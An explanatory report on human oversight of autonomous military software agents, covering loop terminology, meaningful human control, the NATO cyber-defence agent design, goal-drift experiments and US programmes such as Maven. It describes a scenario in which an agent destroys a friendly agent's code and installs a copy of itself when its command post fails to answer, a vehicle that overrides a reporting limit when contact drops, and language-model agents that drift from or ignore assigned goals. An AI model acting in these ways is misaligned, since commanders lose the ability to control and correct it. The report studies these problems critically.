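# Human oversight of autonomous military software agents

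## What is an autonomous military software agent, and who controls it?

An autonomous military software agent is a program that receives an objective from a person and then chooses and carries out its own steps towards it. The objective might be to keep a supply network running or to get a brigade across a river by dawn. The program decides what information to gather, what to do first and when to change its plan. Armed forces are adopting these agents for work ranging from guarding computer networks to steering groups of drones. The controller is the person who gives the agent its objective and then has the job of supervising it.

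*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) describes software as having agency when it pursues an assigned goal without explicit instructions on procedure, acts on its surroundings without a human intermediary, and adapts to unforeseen circumstances. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, so no sharp line separates agents from other programs. Most military software is simpler and follows a procedure that its programmers wrote in advance. For example, a filter that blocks traffic from a list of addresses will block only those addresses, however the attack develops. Anyone who reads the list can predict what the filter will do, but an agent has no such list to read.

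An agent works in a cycle. Given an objective, it reads sensor feeds, logs or databases to sense its surroundings, decides on a step, acts through the tools it can reach, and starts the next step from the result. In the typical design that Richard and colleagues describe, a large general-purpose AI model chooses each step, and the software around it supplies memory, tools and a control loop that repeatedly calls the model. Some agents keep their memory between sessions, so the program that an incoming watch takes over may not behave as it did a week earlier. An agent's trajectory is its full sequence of queries, tool calls and hand-offs to other programs.

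### Three families of agent

Network-defence agents protect computer systems. For example, a controller might tell an agent to keep a base's logistics network available and remove intruders. If the agent finds an account being used to copy files at three in the morning, it might lock the account, disconnect the infected server from the network and move that server's work to a spare. The agent chooses which account to lock and which spare to use without specific instructions from anyone.

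Planning and targeting agents work out what a force should do next. Richard and colleagues sketch a planning agent that takes a campaign objective from commanders and generates possible courses of action. Software called an orchestrator splits the objective into tasks, assigns them to specialised subagents, and combines the results into whole plans. One subagent models supply, another strike options, and another intelligence collection. If the enemy moves or the weather changes, the agent reorders its priorities and updates the options without being asked. Targeting agents do similar work, but only on what to strike. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of agents for battle management and targeting.

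Other agents direct groups of vehicles. The US Air Force, for example, is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case against the usual vocabulary of oversight, quotes Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, as saying that "the manned aircraft is essentially calling plays". Like a football coach, the pilot chooses the play, and the software flies the uncrewed aircraft to carry it out. Vehicles that coordinate among themselves, without a person directing each one, form a swarm.

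Only some of these agents are weapons, but nearly all the terms used to discuss their oversight come from debates about weapons. The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers only weapon systems and expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities. It therefore does not cover the network-defence agent above. On a plain reading, it does not cover the planning agent either, although that agent may have much more influence over who gets hurt.

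### Command, control and the people who hold them

Armed forces use "command and control" as a single phrase for a designated commander's authority over the forces assigned to a mission. Richard and colleagues distinguish the two terms. Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control modifies those conditions as events unfold. For example, a colonel exercises command by ordering a river crossing by dawn, and whoever reroutes the column when the bridge goes down at midnight exercises control.

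Doctrine defines command and control less neatly. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that under Australian doctrine a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and commands by deciding and leading. Control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinate organisations do. On either account, the person who states the purpose is commanding, whatever happens next.

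Most Western forces profess mission command, a philosophy with roots in the Prussian army some 150 years ago. A superior gives the commander's intent, which is the purpose of the operation and the end state it should reach, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. An objective typed into an agent looks much like such an order. But Hepworth and colleagues, who want to extend mission command to machines, adopt an assessment in which mutual trust does not carry over to machines at all, while shared understanding, intent and initiative carry over only in some contexts. A commander can gain confidence in a machine by watching it perform, but the machine cannot trust the commander in return. A captain who receives a vague order can usually guess which ways of carrying it out the colonel would find unacceptable. With an agent, someone has to specify those limits in advance or hope that its training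 covered them.

The commander is the officer with legal authority over the operation. The controller is sometimes the same person, but may instead be a duty officer in another country who typed the agent's objective and can see its display. When they are two people, it is quite possible that neither has complete information.

Some of the control also passes to the software. The definition of control that Richard and colleagues use does not specify who performs each function, so a planning agent that reorders its priorities when the enemy moves is exercising control in their sense. By choosing which databases and sensors to query, the agent also determines what information commanders can reason from, a choice that would otherwise fall to the staff. The same researchers point out that armed forces can hand over decisions like this without explicitly deciding to.

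### In, on and off the loop

People usually describe human involvement in terms of a loop, the cycle of decisions that ends in an action. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop can veto actions under way. A person off the loop, or out of it, has no part once the system is launched. DiNapoli traces the idea to a 1965 review for NASA and takes the three definitions from a 2012 report on armed robots by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. The Pentagon's directive has near equivalents for the first two. As quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it says a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, while an operator-supervised weapon can select and engage targets itself, but the operator can override it.

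Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on how the loop is defined. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates to keep a car's distance from the traffic ahead. A driver who steers and switches the system on is in the loop if the loop is driving as a whole, but on it if the loop is only the management of speed. The pilot who calls plays for uncrewed aircraft could likewise be described as in the loop or on it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. By his definition, a controller who sets an objective and then waits is also out of the loop.

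Even when everyone agrees on whether a person is in or on the loop, the label doesn't show what that person knows. DiNapoli's example is the US Army's C-RAM, a gun that detects, tracks and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target, which formally puts a human in the loop, but has very little time to do so before the gun fires hundreds of rounds. DiNapoli observes that, as far as the label goes, the operator might as well be asleep. Someone on the loop who has studied the system and the area for weeks may even understand an engagement better than someone in the loop who has two seconds to decide whether to press a button.

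Official usage is no more consistent. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". These statements can both be true, depending on which decisions count as critical, but the term "in the loop" does not specify that.

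### What the person supplies

It is more useful to ask what the person contributes. In the base network example, the controller gives the agent an objective, which is to keep logistics available and remove intruders. She may add limits, for instance that the agent works only inside the base's own network and never touches the hospital's machines. Such limits on task, place, time, targets and tools make up the agent's mission envelope. She may also require the agent to get her approval for single actions, such as cutting off a server. Or she may keep a veto, so that a warning appears on her screen and the agent cuts off the server after sixty seconds unless she stops it.

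These forms of control require very different things of her. To set the objective, she only needs to know what she wants. To set limits, she needs some foresight, because she has to think of the hospital before the agent reaches it. Her approval means little unless she understands the particular action in front of her and what will follow from it. To veto an action, she needs all of this and must also be awake, looking at the right screen and still connected during the sixty seconds she has to respond.

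A person is "in the loop" if the agent needs their approval to act, "on the loop" if they can veto its actions, and "off the loop" if they can do neither. These labels depend only on the power to approve or veto, not on whether the person wrote the agent's objective and limits or how carefully they did so.

The balance among the four shifts as software does more. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, sets out five levels of autonomy. When a system only gathers data and makes recommendations, the human decides directly. At the middle level, the human oversees the system and can intervene. Once a system selects and executes actions within a defined set of missions, humans exercise their authority earlier, through design and authorisation. At the highest level, people keep strategic oversight but have no part at the moment of action.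 The scheme is conceptual and includes no measurements. If it is roughly right, control depends more on the objective and the limits as autonomy increases, and the controller writes both before the system acts.

### How much human involvement is enough?

Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that people must have enough understanding, time and authority to govern a system's use of force. The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase, and its *Killer Robots* (2013) asked the UK government to commit to such control over individual attacks. Article 36 (2016) later reasoned that hardly anyone accepts a machine applying force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without any understanding of the situation, is not exercising substantive control.

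The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread quickly, though not always in full. In November 2013, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* put it to diplomats at the UN weapons convention in Geneva. Others shortened it to "meaningful human control". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that readers could then take it to mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or attacks. Hepworth and colleagues record that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

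The slightly older American alternative comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the 2023 revision kept this wording, and the Arms Control Association pointed out that it again did not explain "appropriate levels". AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update.

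The two formulas set different requirements. Article 36 wants a person to control each attack. The American sentence, read by itself, requires a weapon's design to allow human judgment, so a weapon could meet it even when its operator exercises very little.

Agents also make it common for a human to set only some parameters of a mission, a case Article 36 anticipated in 2013. It observed in a paper that no one envisaged a weapon for which a human had not set some of these parameters, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". Suppose an officer tells a planning agent to cut an enemy brigade off from its fuel by Thursday. The agent chooses which reports to query, splits the work among subagents, discards most of what they produce and returns three options, each with a paragraph of explanation. The officer reads them and approves the second, and aircraft destroy two bridges and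 a depot. She was in the loop, since nothing happened without human approval. But she specified only the objective and the deadline herself, and she may not know why the depot was on the list, how old the report about it was, or whether the agent had dropped an option that spared the bridges.

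## How does a high-level objective become specific actions?

A high-level objective specifies the desired result and the limits, but not the steps. Software has to interpret the words, break the objective into subgoals, assign those to agents or vehicles, and turn each assignment into movements or commands. It repeats some of this whenever conditions change. Each stage involves choices that the person who gave the order did not make.

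In a hypothetical case, a navy lieutenant controls four small uncrewed aircraft and two uncrewed boats from an office inland. At 19:00 she types an order to watch the 60 kilometres of coast between the lighthouse and the river mouth until 06:00. The fleet must stay radio-silent, give priority to fast boats and avoid the zone around the oil terminal.

### What the words mean

"Watch" could mean checking every kilometre of coast at regular intervals, or watching the two beaches where a boat could land and checking the rest now and then. "Fast" needs a number, and a threshold of 25 knots will flag the evening ferry as well as smugglers. The zone might cover only the water, or the air above it as well.

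"Radio silence" is the hardest term to interpret. A strict reading forbids all transmissions, including the boats' radar and the links the vehicles use to share their positions. An aircraft that spots a fast boat could then report it only after landing, which defeats the purpose of most watches. A looser reading allows one short transmission per sighting. The lieutenant probably knows which reading she meant, but she did not specify it.

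A person or the software still settles each of these points. An engineer may have put 25 knots in a settings file two years ago. If a language model reads the order, it may choose a meaning for "watch" as it does so. Well-designed software might ask her about the radio, if its designers foresaw the question. She could have settled all of these points herself with four more sentences, but the order would still have left others open.

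### Dividing up the coast

Next the software turns the objective into subgoals, such as covering the coast, telling ferries from smugglers, following fast boats and keeping enough fuel to last until morning. It then assigns vehicles to them. Suppose two aircraft fly while the other two refuel, and each flying aircraft patrols 30 kilometres of coast at 90 kilometres an hour. Each pass takes 20 minutes, so the aircraft returns to the same end of its stretch about every 40 minutes. A boat doing 40 knots covers nearly 50 kilometres in that time. The aircraft cover the whole coast, but a fast boat could still come from well out to sea and reach shore unseen between passes.

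The software could instead keep both aircraft over the landing beaches, which closes the gap there but widens it everywhere else. Either plan satisfies the order. Which one the lieutenant gets depends on whether the allocation program minimises the longest time any stretch goes unseen, the fuel burned, or the expected number of fast boats missed. An engineer chose that measure, and the program calculated the plan from it. The lieutenant may see the result as coloured sectors on a map, with no indication that a different measure would have produced a different plan.

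### Movements and changes of plan

Each assignment then becomes a series of small commands. For a vehicle, these are waypoints, heights and camera angles. For a software agent, they are tool calls, structured requests to another program, such as a query to a shipping database. This step still involves choices. An autopilot that has to stay out of the oil terminal's zone needs a safety margin for wind and current, and a margin of 200 metres produces quite a different patrol from a margin of two kilometres.

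At 02:10 an aircraft detects a boat heading towards the terminal at 35 knots. The aircraft follows it because fast boats have priority, though this leaves half the coast unwatched. The boat then enters the zone that the aircraft must not enter. The aircraft could stop at the edge, fly round and wait on the far side, or break radio silence to hand the chase to an uncrewed boat. The lieutenant didn't say which should give way, the priority or either of the two prohibitions, so the software ranks them, probably using weights that an engineer set for a different mission. She can still broadcast new orders, since the vehicles can receive them without transmitting. But because the vehicles send no reports, she has no reason to, and she may not learn what happened until morning.

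An autonomous system can cause problems without using a weapon. In *Meaningful human command*, Kate Devitt (2023) gives the example of a commander who authorises a fleet of uncrewed underwater vehicles to cross a stretch of ocean. The vehicles might damage a protected reef or stray into another state's waters.

### Preset plays and behaviour rules

Older ways of directing groups of vehicles leave much less for the software to decide. A preset play is a named manoeuvre designers have worked out in advance, with a few blanks for the controller to fill in. The fighter pilot who calls plays for uncrewed aircraft works this way. If the lieutenant's fleet had a play called "barrier patrol", she would enter two end points, a finishing time and the speed that counts as fast. The play would already specify the spacing, the roles and the response to a contact. Its designers would also have decided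 whether a sighting justifies breaking radio silence, and she could look that up. If she had rehearsed the play, she could predict most of what the fleet would do that night.

When no play fits the objective, the operator again has to work out the steps herself. For example, if the barrier patrol can't exclude a forbidden zone in the middle, she has to run two patrols, one on each side of the terminal, and manage the gap between them.

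With behaviour rules, nobody assigns tasks, and every vehicle follows the same list of rules. An aircraft might keep a kilometre from its nearest neighbour, head for water it has not seen lately, turn towards anything fast and turn back at the edge of the zone. The rules are short and simple, but it isn't obvious from them what six aircraft will do together. With this list, every aircraft in range turns towards the first fast boat, leaving the coast behind them unwatched. A designer could add a rule that only the nearest aircraft responds, but under radio silence an aircraft may not know whether it is the nearest.

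Some researchers have tried to give people more ways to steer swarms without handing over the whole plan. Hepworth and colleagues describe JSwarm, a command language that borrows its structure from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language, so that short phrases from a person map directly onto instructions for the swarm. Devitt suggests running a swarm many times in simulation and showing people the varied results, so that they can write better guidance before using the swarm. With either approach, a person makes more of the choices earlier.

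### An agent built to lose contact

Preset plays and fixed rules both work less well in situations nobody planned for. From 2016, a NATO research group worked on an agent that makes its own plans, for use where human help may not arrive. In *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, Theron, Kott and Panico (2018) argue that such an agent is needed because human security staff cannot easily reach isolated vehicles and sensors, or react as fast as the attackers move. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), a later overview, calls the agent "a doer, not merely a watcher".

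Kott, Théron and colleagues set out the design in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (2018, revised 2019). At that time, they knew of no agent that could do all of it. They picture a single vehicle, ship or drone whose computers may already contain enemy malware. The enemy is jamming the radio, and any crew on board lack both the time and the skill to fight malware.

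The architecture has fourteen components, and five of them form the core. Sensing collects data from the computers and from the agent itself. World state identification compares those data with patterns the agent has learned, looking for an anomaly or a risk. If it finds one, planning uses a repertoire of possible actions to propose one or more responses. Action selection ranks the proposals by factors such as cost, speed and risk, and drops any that don't suit the agent's goals or the circumstances. Action execution carries out the chosen plan, checks whether each step worked and what it changed, and adjusts the plan if something went wrong. The other nine components are five supporting functions, including learning, stealth and negotiation with other agents, and four data stores, which hold the agent's picture of its world and its goals.

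Agents can reassign work by negotiating with each other, without involving a person. In one of Kott and colleagues' examples, an agent warns a neighbour that a program both are running is malicious. The neighbour may shut the program down at once, or finish its current plan first. It may also ignore the warning, or agree to shut the program down only if the first agent takes over one of its tasks.

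Kott and colleagues say that a remote controller, either a person or an automated command post, should be able to observe the agent fully, direct it, change its actions and even update its software. They add that jamming will often make this impossible, so the agent must be able to do most or all of its work alone. The agent may delete or quarantine software under rules of engagement, which are the standing limits on when and how a force may act. Kott and colleagues accept the risk that the agent will break the friendly computer it is protecting, to be weighed against the death or destruction that the enemy might cause if the agent did nothing.

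In their procedure for a doubtful case, an agent that finds a suspicious application asks the command post whether to delete it. If an authenticated answer arrives, the agent checks whether it can comply, then replies that it will or explains why it cannot. If no answer arrives, the agent decides for itself.

A scenario reprinted with the architecture shows how quickly that could happen. An agent called Blue-17 detects probable malware a fifth of a second after the start and contacts its command post almost immediately. At three seconds, with no reply, it asks two neighbouring agents. At twelve seconds, still without a reply, it traps the malware in a decoy system to watch what the attacker does, because it is not confident that it has identified the threat correctly. At 23 seconds a neighbour, Blue-23, replies, but the reply's signature fails a check. By 28 seconds Blue-17 has quarantined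 or destroyed Blue-23's code, and it then installs a copy of itself in its place. The timings are only illustrative, but the command post has less than three seconds to answer before Blue-17 turns to its neighbours, which is barely enough time for a person to read the message.

Blue-17's first response was cautious and presumably reversible. Its second destroyed a friendly agent on another device, and the scenario gives no evidence for doing so except the bad signature. This is hard to reconcile with the main design, which allows destructive actions only on the computer where the acting agent resides. The scenario's authors warn against an agent that concludes from such episodes that asking the command post is generally fruitless and stops asking.

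The design is much less detailed about how people set or overrule the agent's goals, which is what matters most to the lieutenant. It includes a store for goals and a component to manage them, but Kott and colleagues list methods for people to define goals and embed them in the agent as a research challenge. They also leave open how and why someone should overrule an agent's goals.

### A language model as orchestrator

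That entry point looks easy with a language-model orchestrator, because the lieutenant can give the order in ordinary English. The lieutenant's words go into the model's prompt, the text it works from, along with the developers' standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The orchestrator makes a plan and gives parts of it to subagents, which are often copies of the same model with narrower instructions and their own tools. It reads their results before it writes the next instructions.

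In the NATO design, the goals, the world model and the list of possible actions are separate components, and an engineer could in principle inspect each one. A language model does much of its interpretation and planning in a single stream of text, so an engineer may not be able to find a specific point where "watch" was taken to mean every 40 minutes. The written plan may not mention that interpretation, and even if it does, the plan may not accurately reflect the model's reasoning.

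Agents also reword instructions each time they hand them off. Suppose the orchestrator tells the subagent that flies the northern aircraft to search its sector for vessels above 25 knots, but doesn't mention the restricted zone around the oil terminal because it is outside that sector. Three hours later the wind shifts, and the subagent plans a route home that uses less fuel but crosses the zone. The subagent has obeyed the instruction it received, and the orchestrator's plan looked correct when it was written. An autopilot that refuses to enter the zone would catch this error, but it would not catch a subagent that had stopped giving priority to fast boats.

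Richard and colleagues describe the general problem by distinguishing the model, the agent built around it, and the deployed system of several agents and their operators. Within an agent, each output becomes the input to the next step, so a small early variation can change every later step. Within a deployed system, individually valid outputs can conflict when combined. For example, the subagents for the aircraft and the boats might each reasonably assume that the other is covering a bay, and so both leave it uncovered. Agents can also choose new sources or tools while running, and the system can acquire new subagents after testers have certified it. Listing who decided what on the coastal watch would then require first identifying which subagents were involved.

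### Can a machine follow a commander's intent?

Armed forces already know how to give people vague orders and get good results. If the lieutenant gave her order to a chief petty officer with two patrol boats, he would probably ask before leaving harbour whether a sighting justified breaking radio silence. He would already know what "watch" meant, because he and the lieutenant learned it in the same exercises. He could object that two boats cannot cover 60 kilometres. He would also know that he might be court-martialled for sailing through the terminal's zone to save fuel, even if nobody was looking at the time.

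Shared training, the chance to question an order and the threat of punishment all reduce what a vague order leaves open. Software can reproduce some of this. The NATO agent can reply that it cannot comply and explain why, and a planner can state its understanding of the order before it starts. But software asks only about ambiguities it has detected. Developers can retrain or withdraw an agent after it performs badly, but the agent has no reason to fear this beforehand in the way a sailor fears a court martial. People also misread orders. Hepworth and colleagues quote researchers who find considerable differences in how Western forces practise mission command, so an officer from an allied navy might share less of the lieutenant's understanding than the chief does.

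Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless think that commander's intent is the right model for machines. They argue that meaningful human control is the wrong requirement in war, because it depends on a communications link that the enemy can jam and gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. They propose replacing it with "meaningful human command", which is mission command with a machine as the subordinate. The machine may even split up the mission and delegate the parts to other machines. Devitt had earlier used the phrase for a different idea, modelled on the directives that patients write in case they later cannot decide for themselves. Under her proposal, commanders would deliberate in advance about what a system may do in given circumstances and record their decisions as a kind of contract.

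Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional story about an autonomous ground vehicle. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences keep the evacuation aircraft away, so the commander gives the job to the vehicle by voice. It offers three routes, and he picks the partly covered one. He tells it to put concealment before speed and to report if its exposure rises above normal limits. If leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify him and recommend what to do. The vehicle repeats the mission back to him and leaves.

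Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour will add 7 per cent. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle sends another to say that it is in a communications dead zone and is starting the detour immediately. The commander receives the news when the vehicle is partway round and approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

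Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working as it should, and a good human driver might well have done the same. But the 5 per cent limit was there to bring the commander into the decision, and it failed to do so the one time it mattered. If a vehicle may set a limit aside whenever a message fails, the limit holds only while the radio works. Both this vehicle and the NATO cyber agent gain authority when the human goes silent. A designer could instead make the vehicle wait or turn back, but that might have killed the soldier in the story. On the coastal watch, where silence is part of the order, the same default would mean the fleet never left harbour. The commander should at least be the one who chooses between those defaults, and should do so knowingly.

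The order also contains a small ambiguity, like many in the coastal watch. The commander limited the delay from leaving the route, but didn't say whether the vehicle should add the slowdown to the detour, which would bring the total to 9 or 10 per cent. A driver who had worked with him for a year could probably tell what he meant.

The argument also relies too heavily on the story. Hepworth and colleagues started from an assessment by Robert Bunker, who found that most of mission command applies to machines only in part. Using the story, they change his verdict on understanding, intent, orders and initiative to yes, with the qualification that understanding means "functional confidence" and initiative stays within bounds. But they wrote the vehicle's behaviour themselves, so the story shows that the idea is coherent, not that a machine can behave this way. Later in the same chapter they concede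 that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

They also give a good example of how people might misjudge such a machine. A supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function, the formula that scores its choices, favours familiar data, but the soldiers take this for loyalty. The analogy with mission command seems sound for writing orders, since purpose, limits and reporting triggers are useful to any subordinate. It gives much weaker grounds for expecting a machine to fill the gaps in an order as a trusted sergeant would.

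### Do agents keep to the goal they received?

All this assumes that the agent keeps pursuing the objective. Researchers have tested that assumption directly with language-model agents, though not in military settings. The two experiments below mainly used a simulated stock market, with models from 2025 or earlier. They measured drift towards a competing goal, not breaches of a fixed prohibition such as the lieutenant's zone.

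Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made each agent the portfolio manager of an invented investment firm. The system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, set its goal as either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news and emails that pushed against this goal, though none directly told it to change the goal. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent put into stocks that suited its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share it put into them under pressure. An agent whose share fell from 80 to 60 per cent would score 0.2. Possible scores range from 0 to 1.

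The researchers tested four models with 20 random variations each. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to pursue only the stated goal and ignore the other one, removed nearly all of the drift. Pressure worked best when it appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for instance by mentioning the needs of pension funds, and blunt demands had less effect.

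Forceful wording helped less when the agent had to switch goals. In another test, the agent first pursued profit until the fund reached a set size, then had to return to cutting emissions. The aircraft that chases a fast boat and must then go back to its patrol faces a similar switch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Agents were generally worse at selling their old holdings than at buying the right new ones. Arike and colleagues think the agents tend to continue whatever pattern fills their recent record, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

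*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and a slightly different score. Under similar pressure and with a forceful prompt, all the newer models stayed at or very near zero drift for 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash picked up the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason at length before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

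This seems the more relevant result for an orchestrator, because its subagents regularly continue work that another agent began. How far the result applies to orchestrators is less certain. The trading runs used ten random variations per condition, and results often differed between runs of the same model. In a second setting, a simulated emergency room, the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the environment. Arike and colleagues had also cautioned that real agents would seldom have two such clearly opposed goals or face such persistent pressure.

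Menon and colleagues also tested changing the goal partway through. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its system prompt to ask for lower emissions, without sending it a message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons first usually switched. The test may overstate the danger, because a controller would be more likely to send a new order than to edit the old one silently. Still, a lieutenant who changes her fleet's objective at midnight would want evidence that the change had taken effect, and she would not get any under radio silence.

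## Where do armed forces use such agents today?

The lieutenant's coastal watch is hypothetical, but the US military is paying companies to develop software that could take an order like hers and divide the work among a mixed fleet. The military already uses other software to propose targets in war and to search its own networks for intruders. These programmes are at very different stages.

| Programme | Purpose | Stage by November 2026 | Main evidence |
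|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Combines intelligence and proposes targets | Used in combat | Official statements, and outside reporting on particular strikes |
| Agent Network | Scans intelligence and offers commanders options | Announced in June | Official statements |
| Army Cyber Command's agents | Search Army networks and do other cyber work | In use on live networks | The command's own statements |
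| Project Griffin | Responds to intrusions on Army networks | Pilot contracts since October | Official statements |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | Lets one operator direct a mixed fleet | In a competition with live testing, no results yet | Official statements |

All five are American, so they are a poor guide to how Ukraine, China or European countries divide such work between people and software. Most of the evidence also comes from officials who run the programmes or from companies that sell to them.

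### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is the only such system with a public record of use in a major war, and much of it is not an agent. Project Maven began in 2017 as an experiment in finding objects in drone footage. The contractor Palantir has since turned it into a much larger system, which Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes as an overlay that combines sensor data, satellite imagery and intelligence on enemy troops. In a demonstration posted online, a Pentagon official showed Maven turning an observed threat into a targeting workflow. The software evaluated the available forces and presented options, and the commander's role was to choose one. Staff can also query the system in ordinary English through a language model.

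A workflow like this may follow a fixed procedure, which would make it more like a filter than an agent. But the Pentagon's AI toolkits also let users with little programming skill build semi-autonomous agents for routine tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026).

The same article quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying in May that Operation Epic Fury, the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, used Maven to conduct strikes on "13,000 targets in 38 days". The total seems sound. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also gave a figure of more than 13,000 on 8 April, as LatestLY reported. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, had counted more than 11,000 by 28 March in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The average is about 340 targets a day. The Center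 for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the pace after three weeks at 300 to 500 a day.

Maven's contribution to each strike is much less clear. It might have found a missile launcher in an image that no analyst had looked at, or merely displayed an air base that had been on a target list for years. Either case would count towards the 13,000. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools could cut some work from hours or days to seconds, but DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the tools.

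Usage figures show that staff relied on the system heavily. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September. During the campaign, peak daily use rose to about 45 times its earlier level, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. But writing summaries and proposing targets both use tokens, so this measure doesn't show how much of the use was for targeting.

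Caine also said that more than 4,000 of the targets emerged in real time, about a hundred a day. Planners can study a fixed headquarters for months, but a mobile launcher may leave within the hour. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the time operators have to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small". Stanley maintains that a human always analyses the situation and applies context and legal judgement. Neither man gives a figure in minutes. At 340 targets a day, twenty review teams working twelve hours each would have about 40 minutes per target and five teams would have about ten, so the daily total alone doesn't show who is right.

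An earlier case shows how much can depend on what the software brings to a person's attention. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, retells an episode from Katrina Manson's book on Maven. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A third, who lost an arm, told NPR that they were labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. The commander decided to strike, but might never have considered the vehicle without Maven.

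Maven's role in a much deadlier strike is still unclear. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile or bomb hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Breaking Defense puts it at 175 or more. Media reports citing US officials have confirmed American involvement and attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its own findings.

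A planner working from a paper list could make the same mistake with outdated intelligence. Larry Lewis, who founded an AI centre at the Center for Naval Analyses, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. If AI simply copies existing procedures, he argues, it can make such errors faster. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer believes the Minab strike exposed a known hazard of semi-autonomous warfare.

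Feldstein also criticises the objective, saying that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. According to Axios reporting cited by O'Connor, Cooper told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

### Options within seconds

The Agent Network is meant to automate more of the work that comes before a commander's decision. The Pentagon announced it on 25 June 2026, with its Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners and Palantir among the contractors. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Because the agents scan constantly,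 an option could presumably appear before anyone has asked for one.

The release does not describe what a commander enters, how many options appear or what evidence comes with them. It states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This may well be true if selecting means making the final choice, but an agent that narrows thousands of reports to a few options has also made a selection. That kind of selection is hard to avoid in "predictive targeting", which is one of the network's planned uses, according to MeriTalk.

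The system was not necessarily finished at launch. The department promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation throughout development and fielding, but the release contains no results.

Danti's intelligence agents give some idea of what a commander could see alongside an option. They compare imagery, sensor data and public reporting, and mark where they are uncertain. Operators can examine the evidence in a shared workspace. ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform* reports the company's claim that US special operations staff used the product in a 2026 exercise in Europe. The claim does not include how often operators opened the evidence or found mistakes in it.

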